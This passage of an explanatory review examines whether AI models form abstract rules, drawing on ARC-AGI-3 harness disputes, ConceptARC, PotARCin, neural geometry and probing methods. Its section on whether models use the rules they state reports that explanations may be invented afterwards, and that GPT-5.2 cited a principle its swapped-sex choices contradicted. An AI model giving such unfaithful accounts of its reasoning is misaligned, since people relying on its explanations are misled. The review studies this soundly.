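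The models also treated unfamiliar games as Tetris, Frogger, Breakout or other games from their training data, and wasted actions on moves that would make sense there. Broad pretraining hurt their performance here, because they applied old concepts to games that were only superficially similar. Winning a level could also mislead a model about the rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while assuming that a click teleports its character. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking.

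By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, and by late October OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness. The replays show a clear change in behaviour. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model made up a compact notation as it played and used it to record where objects were, which rules applied and which moves came next. This is much closer to forming and using a concept than the earlier models' guesses about Tetris were.

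### One model, two scores

The same GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness. The dispute over which figure to believe had begun on July 29, when OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI found that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

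OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarise old material, called "compaction", instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI argued that it trains its models with these settings and that customers use them the same way, so the official score partly measured the harness.

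ARC Prize defends its standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company. The model receives all the information it needs and must select what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to work with this interface. But The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's case. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report them along with the cost, but he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark.

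ARC Prize now publishes both figures. Its results for Astra on the semi-private games also vary with the amount of reasoning the model may do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking in the notes, which the harness keeps. OpenAI's settings also made a large difference when there was supposedly no private reasoning to retain, so much of the benefit may come from a better record of the game.

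The higher figure is more relevant to whether a model can work out new rules, because human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago and the settings contain no information about the games. With those settings, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The lower figure also depends on how well a model chooses what to write down before it loses everything else. That skill is useful, but a person could lack it without seeming unable to abstract.

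The choice of settings also affects comparisons between companies' models. In the December results that Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with their providers' settings. On the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%.

Harnesses designed for the games can raise scores further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way, compared with 13.33% in the official test on the same games. However, the team reran low-scoring games and kept the better result, and anyone can study the public games in advance. The harness also requires models to turn observations into a rule, a step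 that the models in ARC Prize's replays often left out.

### Chollet's reading and the case against it

Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize conclude that pretraining alone does not produce the ability to form new rules. In their view, a language model without a reasoning stage retrieves patterns from its training data and interpolates between them. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the newest such models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Scores rose only when systems began to adapt during the test, by reasoning at length, searching or training on the examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that even then, a model reasons well only in areas its knowledge covers.

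The models may instead have had more ability than the tests brought out. GPT-4o's 50% supports this interpretation, as does the rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's score without any change to its weights. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores on the games depend more on perception than on planning, because a language model receives a picture as a long list of numbers. The paper's system averaged 72.5 on the public games, using an open model on a single graphics card. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on the private games with 72.56%. Its mid-year entry was a small open language model that wrote and ran Python (ARC Prize, 2026).

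Both sides have had to concede points. Two months before o3's result, Knoop and Chollet (2024) argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning was not enough. One can count o3's long reasoning as a kind of program search, but mvakde's transformer has no such stage and still solves nearly half of ARC-AGI-1. The claim that models reason well only where they have knowledge is also hard to reconcile with Astra's results on games designed to be new. Practice on similar games could explain some of that success, because the format has been public since March. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but notes that the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

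Even when a test underestimates a model's ability, that ability may have come from something other than pretraining. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra are reasoning models, and their reinforcement learning may have taught them to form and check hypotheses. GPT-4o had no such reasoning training, so its programs are better evidence of what pretraining contributes. They suggest that pretraining supplies many candidate rules, but something else has to choose among them.

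## Whether correct answers rest on the intended rule

ARC scores count only correct grids, so a solver gets full credit for a right answer even if it used a different rule from the one the designer intended. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced an easier set of puzzles to examine the concepts behind the answers more closely. The researchers chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", and wrote ten puzzles by hand for each. Every puzzle has three test inputs, for a total of 480 test inputs.

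The ten puzzles for a concept use it in different ways. In one puzzle for "same and different", the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape. In another, it compares two halves of a grid and keeps both only if they are identical. A solver can sometimes get one puzzle right with a shortcut, such as copying the input unchanged, but the same shortcut is unlikely to work for all ten.

With three guesses per input, people solved 83% to 97% of the inputs for each concept, while GPT-4 scored below 30% on every concept but one. Many human mistakes were near misses. For example, one person copied an object to the right place, as the rule required, but also deleted the original.

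### Grading the rule as well as the answer

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to state its rule along with its answer. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that also fit the examples, and wrong rules that don't. They did the same with rules that people had written in the 2023 study.

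In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated this rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stands for each colour, and removing the first two. This fits the examples, but the numbers are an arbitrary code, and Gemini's answer was wrong. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which doesn't fit the examples. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude looked for the rarest colours and took the one with the second-smallest number, which happened to be correct.

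The table shows the results when the models could use Python. The three middle columns divide the correct answers, and the last column covers all answers, right or wrong. Some rows add up to less than 100% because the researchers could not classify every rule.

| | Correct answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Intended rule, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 57.3% |
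| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 57.5% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 23.5% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 14.4% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | – |

With text input, o3 and Gemini gave the right answer more often than they found the intended rule, by 18 and 14 percentage points. For Claude the two rates were about equal. With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they gave the right answer, and Gemini stated the rule four times as often. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place. Such visual errors affected 49% of o3's answers to images and 77% of Gemini's.

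The comparison with people is less certain. When o3 was given the tasks as text, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% of people's. But for another 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. The human figure would be 26% if none of those answers were based on the intended rule, and 9% if they were left out. People also saw the tasks as pictures, so they couldn't be misled by the numbers that stood for colours in the text. Nobody has tested whether people would use similar shortcuts if they were given grids of numbers.

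An unintended rule can also be an abstraction. "Remove the two smallest shapes" would apply to shapes of any colour in any position, even if the designers intended a different rule. A rule based on colour numbers, by contrast, fails when the numbering changes. Unintended rules were most common in puzzles about overlapping shapes, where they made up 71% of the models' rules that fit the examples when the puzzles were given as text. In one of these puzzles, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule works for all three of the puzzle's test inputs, so checking the answers would not have revealed that it was unintended.

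### Whether models use the rules they state

A model might reach its answer one way and then state a rule that merely sounds right. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule would produce the model's own answer, and it did in 92% to 98% of cases. Even in those cases, the model could have made up the rule afterwards to fit its answer.

The rules that models state also vary between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the test inputs three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases, although the overall share of each class hardly changed. The results therefore show how often a model states an unintended rule, but not that it has a fixed strategy for a given puzzle. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that, because of this kind of variation, the usual tests of whether explanations are faithful are unsuitable for language models.

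Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by whether they help to predict what a model does next. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a similar patient, once without its explanation and once with it. The score is

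(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises predictors' accuracy from 80% to 86%, it scores 30%, because accuracy rose by 6 of a possible 20 percentage points. The models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, so they contain some information about how the model decides. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

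It is unclear whether the problem shrinks as models grow. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own verdict on it would change, and success rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among commercial models. Neither study used grid puzzles. Stated rules may be more reliable there, because a grid rule is much easier to put into words than a judgement about a patient.

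Some evidence comes from solvers' answers rather than from stated rules. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the ordinary ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves every intended rule unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% and 81% in two runs with digits to 63% and 67% with symbols. Part of its score therefore depended on the familiar format, although rows of punctuation may also be harder to read as a grid. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) searches for programs that would produce a solver's wrong answers. It usually finds several for each answer, so one mistake is not enough to identify the rule the solver used.

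### Five other uses of a rule

Someone who understands a rule can do more with it than answer one question. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to use them. PotARCin, the benchmark that Beger and colleagues published in September 2026, applies the same idea to ARC puzzles. After seeing the examples, a model must do five things:

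- Definition: write a program that carries out the rule and works on hundreds of further grids.
- Classification: decide which of five pairs of grids follow the rule.
- Generation: make up a new pair that follows it.
- Editing: repair a pair that breaks it.
- Inversion: work out a "before" grid that would lead to a given "after" grid.

The researchers used 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 50 new ones they wrote. The table compares results on the usual test, which requires only the answer, with the share of puzzles on which a model passed all five.

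| | Public puzzles, answer | Public puzzles, all five | New puzzles, answer | New puzzles, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

A model's accuracy on answers is a poor guide to how often it passes all five tests. Kimi gave the fewest correct answers on the public puzzles, but passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax. Gemini and Claude had almost the same answer accuracy, but their rates of passing all five tests differed by 21 points.

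Some of the drop occurs because five tests offer more chances to fail than one. GPT-5.4 passed each test on 74% to 85% of the public puzzles. It passed all five on 46.6%, compared with the 34% expected if its successes had been independent. Its successes were therefore correlated across tests. Either puzzles that are easy in every respect or a rule that the model could reuse would produce this pattern.

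The more informative cases are those where a model wrote a correct program for a puzzle but failed another test on it. Based on Beger and colleagues' combined counts for the five models, this happened in 7% of classification judgements, 16% of generated pairs and 10% of inversions. On the new puzzles, the figures were 19%, 40% and 30%. The researchers conclude that models frequently contradict rules they have formalised correctly. However, each test began in a fresh conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again. It may have failed because it inferred a different rule the second time, rather than because it misapplied the right one.

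A model can also pass all five tests by luck. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five and ran ten more rounds with new grids. It failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, though, and reasoning affects scores. Claude's score for all five tests on the public puzzles fell from 37.6% to 21.8% without reasoning.

### Ten test inputs for every puzzle

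ConceptARC has only three test inputs per puzzle, and its puzzles have been on the web since 2023. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, therefore wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts by combining a layout, a selector and an operation. For example, the layout may contain a hollow yellow rectangle and some red markers, the selector picks the markers inside the rectangle, and the operation turns them green. If the selector instead picked the markers above a certain object, the puzzle would be about "above and below".

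The researchers made 100 puzzles per concept, 1,600 in all. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test inputs. Reviewers checked every puzzle and found faults in 6.2%, which the researchers then corrected. A person who was not told the intended concepts identified them 97% of the time.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did best of eight open reasoning models, solving 63.5% of the test inputs. It solved at least one input in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

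A model that either had the rule and always applied it, or had nothing that worked, would solve all ten inputs in about 63% of the puzzles and none in the others. A model with an independent 63.5% chance on each input would solve all ten in only about 1%. Qwen3.5-27B was between these extremes. In 70% of the puzzles it solved some inputs and missed others, so it had a partial rule, a shortcut, or the right rule applied unreliably. A test with a single input would have counted many of these puzzles as solved.

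The model was best at finding the centre of something (83%) and worst at counting (33%), telling same from different (36%) and ordering things (40%). Mondorf and colleagues did not test commercial models, and the leading ones of late 2026 may well be more consistent.

Accuracy across the eight models averaged 54% on the old public puzzles and 31% on the new ones. Mondorf and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the old puzzles in training. Their review suggested that the new puzzles are no harder, though they had no human scores to confirm this. The format may also contribute to the gap. Qwen3.5-27B scored 91% on the old counting puzzles and 33% on the new ones. The old puzzles usually show the count as separate bars, while the new ones draw it as stripes over the original grid. If this difference caused the drop, the model's concept of counting depends on how the answer looks.

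### A small network without broad pretraining

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a transformer with only 18 million weights from scratch, using just the three examples from each of the 1,600 puzzles. It solved 17.6% of the test inputs, and solved all ten test inputs in 2% of the puzzles. When they gave it 24 examples per puzzle, it solved 77.4% of the inputs and all ten in 58.3% of the puzzles, better than any pretrained model they tested.

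A network can therefore learn to apply rules fairly consistently without broad pretraining if it gets enough examples. But the pretrained models had to learn each rule in context from three examples, whereas the small network trained on 38,400 examples from all the puzzles together and had a per-task embedding, as mvakde's transformer did. Its test inputs also came from the same programs as its training examples, so the transfer gap was small. Giving the pretrained models 24 examples as well would make the comparison fairer.

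The results with three examples are more informative about forming a rule from little evidence. Qwen3.5-27B solved 3.6 times as many inputs as the small network. Broad pretraining may be one reason, but the model also has 1,500 times as many weights and had learned to reason at length.

Broad pretraining alone was not enough. Qwen3-32B, an older and slightly larger model from the same company, solved only 10.5% of the inputs, fewer than the small network. It had less than half as much room for reasoning, which may explain part of the difference. In the 2025 study by Beger and colleagues, GPT-4o, which has no reasoning stage, solved 14.6% of the old ConceptARC inputs in text, even though the prompt had it write out its reasoning. o3 solved 77.1%. Later training seems to matter a great deal on these puzzles too.

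### Puzzles that share an operation

To find out which puzzles the models represent as similar, Mondorf and colleagues compared the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B across puzzles. They recorded the activity right after the model had read all three examples and averaged it over eight sets of examples for each puzzle. They then compared a reference puzzle with two others, one with the same operation and one with a different one. They counted how often the puzzle with the same operation was closer to the reference, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

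In the early layers, the puzzles grouped mainly by layout. In later layers they grouped by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. The score for operation peaked at 73.4% in layer 39, where the scores were 64.5% for the benchmark's concepts, 62.5% for layout and 57.7% for the selector. Two puzzles that both move objects therefore tend to produce similar activity, even if one is about "inside and outside" and the other about "above and below".

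To test whether the result arose only because puzzles with the same operation look alike, the researchers compared only puzzles with similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. The peak fell only slightly, to 71.6%. Those visual features and others, used directly without the model, gave about 60%. These results suggest that the model has an abstract representation of operations that it shares across quite different scenes.

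The model may still have concepts such as "inside" even though its activity groups puzzles by operation, because the measure uses all the activity at once and the operation may account for more of it. In the small network, puzzles that expand the edges of objects formed one cluster, within which the "inside" puzzles were separate from the "outside" ones. That network also grouped puzzles by operation more strongly (86.2%) than Qwen3.5-27B did, so broad pretraining is not necessary for this kind of structure.

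Mondorf and colleagues call the link between these representations and the models' answers correlational. They have not shown that a model uses the grouping when it solves a puzzle. To test this, they suggest shifting the model's activity towards the cluster for another operation and checking whether the answer changes to match.

### How consistent people are

People are also inconsistent, and they too evidently settle on rules that the designer did not intend. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 260 people up to 75 ordinary ARC puzzles, with three attempts at each. A supervised group solved 89.5% on average and a larger online group 80.1%. In the online group, the share who succeeded at the first attempt ranged from 12% to 98% across puzzles. Many people also made identical mistakes. In one pattern-completion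 puzzle, 54 people got the answer right at the first attempt, but three particular wrong answers were together more common.

Occasional slips also lower the score when a test requires ten correct answers in a row. Someone who understands a rule perfectly but makes a mistake on one input in ten would get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), which is not so far above Qwen3.5-27B's 23%. But that person would solve 90% of the inputs overall, and the model solved 63.5%, so occasional slips can't account for all of its failures.

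Neither result has a direct human comparison. In the original ConceptARC study, each person saw only one of a puzzle's three test inputs. For the new PotARCin puzzles, the researchers checked only that at least one colleague could find the answer, and did not give people the other five tests. It will remain unclear how much of the inconsistency is specific to the models until people are given the same ten inputs or the same five tests.

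## Abstract representations inside the network

A model can get right answers through several unrelated procedures, and the rule it states may not be the one it used. Researchers therefore also examine a network's internal activity to see whether it has the same form across different cases of a concept. For a given input, each unit in a layer has a level of activity. The levels of two units can be plotted as a point on a plane, and those of 1,000 units as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A variable has an abstract representation if changing it moves the point in the same direction whatever the values of other variables.

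### Four points on a plane

Suppose a network has learned about journeys like Josie's, and one of its layers has only two units. We record their activity when someone sets out or arrives, by car or on foot. Here are two ways the points might lie:

| Situation | Arrangement 1 | Arrangement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting out by car | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Arriving by car | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Setting out on foot | (0, 3) | (2, 5) |
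| Arriving on foot | (2, 4) | (4, 3) |

In both arrangements, a straight line can separate departures from arrivals. In the second, for example, the first unit is above 2.5 for both arrivals and below it for both departures. A linear probe trained on all four situations will therefore classify them all correctly in either arrangement.

The arrangements differ when the probe trains only on car trips. If x and y are the two activities, the probe puts its boundary at 2x + y = 5.5, midway between (1, 1) and (3, 2), and classifies everything above it as an arrival. In arrangement 1, 2x + y is 3 and 8 for the two walking situations, and the probe classifies both correctly. In arrangement 2, the values are 9 and 11, so the probe classifies both as arrivals and is right half the time, no better than guessing. Training on walks and testing on car trips gives the same scores.

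*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines "cross-condition generalisation performance" as a probe's accuracy on conditions left out of its training. It treats a variable as abstract if this accuracy is clearly higher than it would be for points at random locations.

Their second measure, the parallelism score, compares directions. Going from departure to arrival by car moves the point by v₁ = (2, 1). On foot, the move v₂ is (2, 1) in arrangement 1 and (2, −2) in arrangement 2. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two moves,

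cos θ = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|),

which is 1 for the first arrangement and (4 − 2) / (√5 × √8), or about 0.32, for the second.

No single unit in arrangement 1 stands for "arriving", since both units also respond to the means of transport. The means of transport is also abstract, because switching from car to foot always moves the point by (−1, 2). But the four points form a square, and no straight line can separate two opposite corners from the other two. A simple readout therefore could not learn an arbitrary grouping such as "setting out by car or arriving on foot". Bernardi and colleagues show that bending the square into a third dimension lets a simple readout learn any grouping, while readouts of both variables can still generalise well. A network can thus represent a variable abstractly without losing the details of each case.

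### What ordinary decoding misses

Bernardi and colleagues developed these measures for recordings from two monkeys. On each trial, the monkeys saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed at once, without warning. After seeing one or more images under the new rules, the monkeys immediately did better than chance on the others, so they had apparently learned that the rules change together.

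The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. Just before an image appeared, all three areas represented the current set of rules abstractly. After the image appeared, an ordinary linear probe could still decode which set of rules applied from one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation in that area was at chance. Cross-condition generalisation was lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, while the ordinary probe's accuracy did not change significantly.

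A small artificial network showed the same gap between the two measures. It learned to tell whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and ordinary probes could read off nearly all of them. But only probes for the two groupings the network was trained on generalised to digits left out of the probe's training. A successful ordinary probe therefore shows that information is present, but not that the network has organised its activity around that information.

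The conditions left out when computing the cross-condition score are new to the probe, but the monkeys and the network had encountered all of them many times. A low score also does not always mean that the conditions share no structure. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a probe learned to read from people's neurons whether their own position in a game was left or right. It scored 0.73 on the position of the prey they were chasing, but 0.32 on the prey they were ignoring. A score that far below 0.5 means that the neurons encoded the ignored prey's position in nearly the same way as the person's own, but with left and right reversed.

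### Practice on parts of a task

The digit network had labels for both of its abstract variables. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) asked whether training on simple tasks makes a network's representations more abstract, and whether this helps the network with tasks it has never seen.

Each full task combined three rules, such as "both", "red" and "left index finger". The first two determined what to check about a pair of stimuli, and the third concerned which finger to answer with. With four rules of each kind, there were 64 combinations. The researchers used a plain network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Before giving it any full task, they trained it on single rules, pairs of rules or both.

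| Pretraining | All 64 tasks, no practice | New tasks after training on four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | 28.8% |
| Single rules | 31.5% | 58.0% |
| Pairs of rules | 70.6% | 86.8% |
| Both | 92.2% | – |

Guessing would give 25%. People who had practised four of the tasks scored 84.2% on the others.

All three kinds of pretraining raised the parallelism score, and pairs of rules raised it more than single rules did. During pretraining, the score and accuracy on the unseen full tasks rose together (correlation 0.88). Ito and colleagues conclude that the abstract representations directly helped the network generalise. That is plausible, but almost anything that improves steadily in training will correlate with accuracy. Combining single-rule and paired-rule pretraining did not raise the parallelism score significantly above that for pairs alone, although accuracy rose from 71% to 92%, so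 something other than parallelism must explain that gain.

A network without pretraining also generalised, scoring 96% on four unseen tasks after training on the other 60. But it needed up to 4.2 times as many examples as the pretrained network, even counting the examples used in pretraining. Ito and colleagues also designed the pretraining knowing which rules the full tasks would combine, whereas broad pretraining on text is not guaranteed to cover the rules that later tasks combine.

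### Filling in hidden tiles

Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, came closer to ordinary pretraining by training small transformers without labels to fill in hidden tiles on a board. Each board had a uniform background and one or more objects, which were fixed arrangements of up to ten kinds of tile. The same kind of tile appeared in several objects, so a single tile was not enough to identify its object.

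Within the network, the representations of different tiles from the same object became more similar, while those of identical tiles from different objects became less similar. This was clearest in the last attention layer. Just before the output, the representations separated again by kind of tile, which the network had to predict.

Probes gave similar results. In one experiment, each object had two variants that differed in some tiles. A linear probe trained to recognise the objects from one variant recognised the other perfectly at two of the attention layers. Probes for the object also worked at positions within it that were not in their training data, and probes for position generalised to new objects with over 80% accuracy.

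But like the orbit networks, these networks formed only the abstractions that improved their predictions. Some boards contained composite objects made of several smaller ones. When training hid only scattered tiles, the network could work out each missing tile from its neighbours, and Ferry and colleagues found no linearly readable representation of the composites. They did find one when training also hid entire parts.

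### When the probe learns the property itself

Most of this evidence depends on probes, which are themselves trained models. With enough capacity and examples, a probe could learn a property that the network never computed. For example, a probe might identify nouns and verbs from a language model's activity even if that activity only records which word is present, because the probe could learn from its own training data that "dog" is usually a noun.

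Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check this. They gave each word a random label, so that "dog" might count as a verb wherever it occurs. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that reproduces them must have memorised them. Its selectivity is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

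A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, the difference between the two scores. A probe that scores 95% and 70% is less accurate, but its selectivity of 25 points makes it better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that when predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

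Control tasks have problems of their own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, while a control task gives it the same label everywhere. The control is therefore a different and rather trivial task, which a learner can solve by memorisation alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted language model as the probe. It scored 74% on the control task, which made it appear the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The representation itself may make random labels easy to learn, since a representation that records the word provides much of the information needed to predict any label attached to it.

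One alternative, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), applies the compression argument to the probe by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the network's activity. If the probe has to memorise the labels one by one, the message will be long even if the final accuracy is high.

Controls work best when they target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to identify which internal states from a model's written reasoning help the model when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by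 an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Cross-condition tests help with the same problem. A probe that has memorised labels for car trips has nothing stored for walks.

### Swapping internal states

Even a perfect probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Ferry and colleagues tested whether it does by swapping parts of the network's internal states. They ran the network on two boards with the same layout, one with object A and the other with object B, and hid the same tile in both. Partway through the computation, they moved the activity that seemed to encode object B into the run with object A. If the network relies on this activity, it should fill in B's tile on A's board.

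The swap often worked. In two cases that the paper describes in detail, swapping the 10 to 20 most relevant of 64 units was enough, whereas about 40 were needed when the units were chosen at random. When the researchers swapped directions in the space of activity instead of single units, one direction was often enough. The effect was only slightly smaller when they used an average over many of B's tiles, which carried no information about a specific tile.

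Probes could identify the object from the first attention layer onwards, but swapping one tile's representation had most of its effect in the last block. Swaps in earlier layers had more effect when they covered all of the object's tiles. The network had apparently been using the intact tiles to restore the information missing from the swapped one.

A more formal version of this method starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network follows. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses gradient descent to search for the directions of activity that correspond to the algorithm's variables. In one standard task, the input is two pairs of items, and the correct answer is yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. For "star, star, moon, sun" the answer is no, because only the first pair matches.

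A natural algorithm first works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. To test for it, researchers take the part of the network's activity that supposedly encodes "the left pair matches" and replace it with the corresponding part from an input whose left pair doesn't match. If the right pair is also a mismatch, the algorithm would now compare two mismatches and answer yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. The 2023 paper reached 100% and concluded that the network and the symbolic algorithm differed only in implementation.

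### Maps that fit any algorithm

That conclusion depends on the map between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables being simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that arbitrarily complex maps can match almost any algorithm to almost any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it.

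Their experiments also used networks that could not solve the task. Given a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose one. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for language models with random weights.

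A random network can pass the test because it scrambles the input but preserves its information. The map can then compute the order of the names itself and find an internal state that produces the desired output. As with probes, the map may be doing the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

Linear maps were more informative. Their accuracy roughly followed the language model's progress and was close to perfect only when training was complete. But it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Using only linear maps also assumes that networks encode concepts linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

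They tested the flexible map on names that had not occurred in its training, and it failed. This check is useful because a map that has found something real in the network should work for new names, just as a probe for arrivals should work for new means of transport.

The objection is weaker against Ferry and colleagues' swaps, because they exchanged units, or directions found with a linear classifier, and didn't train a map to produce the desired output.

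### Variables in a language model

The best-known study of this kind in a large pretrained model is by Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They examined Llama 3 with 70 billion weights on patterns of the form ABA or ABB. For example, the prompt might contain "sun cup sun", then "pen hat pen", then "fox jar", and the right continuation is "fox". The words are arbitrary, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Llama 3 was right 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence:

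1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the last word of each example with the earlier ones. The second "sun" matches the first, so the heads mark it as "same as the first word", which amounts to the variable A.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, look back from the end of the prompt to the last position of each example. Both examples ended in A, so these heads predict that A comes next.
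3. Retrieval heads, in the late layers, look up which word fills the role of A in the unfinished example and pass on "fox".

To test the first two stages, the researchers used a second prompt, with "cup sun sun", "hat pen pen" and "jar fox". The correct answer is again "fox", but "fox" now has role B. The researchers copied the activity of selected heads from the second prompt into the first. If these heads carried the word itself, the model should still answer "fox". Instead, its answer moved towards "jar", the word in role B in the first prompt, as expected if the heads carried the role.

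Switching off the heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. The researchers had to switch off almost all of the least relevant heads from the same layers to get a similar effect. Sutter and colleagues' objection doesn't apply because the researchers copied the activity of whole heads without fitting a map.

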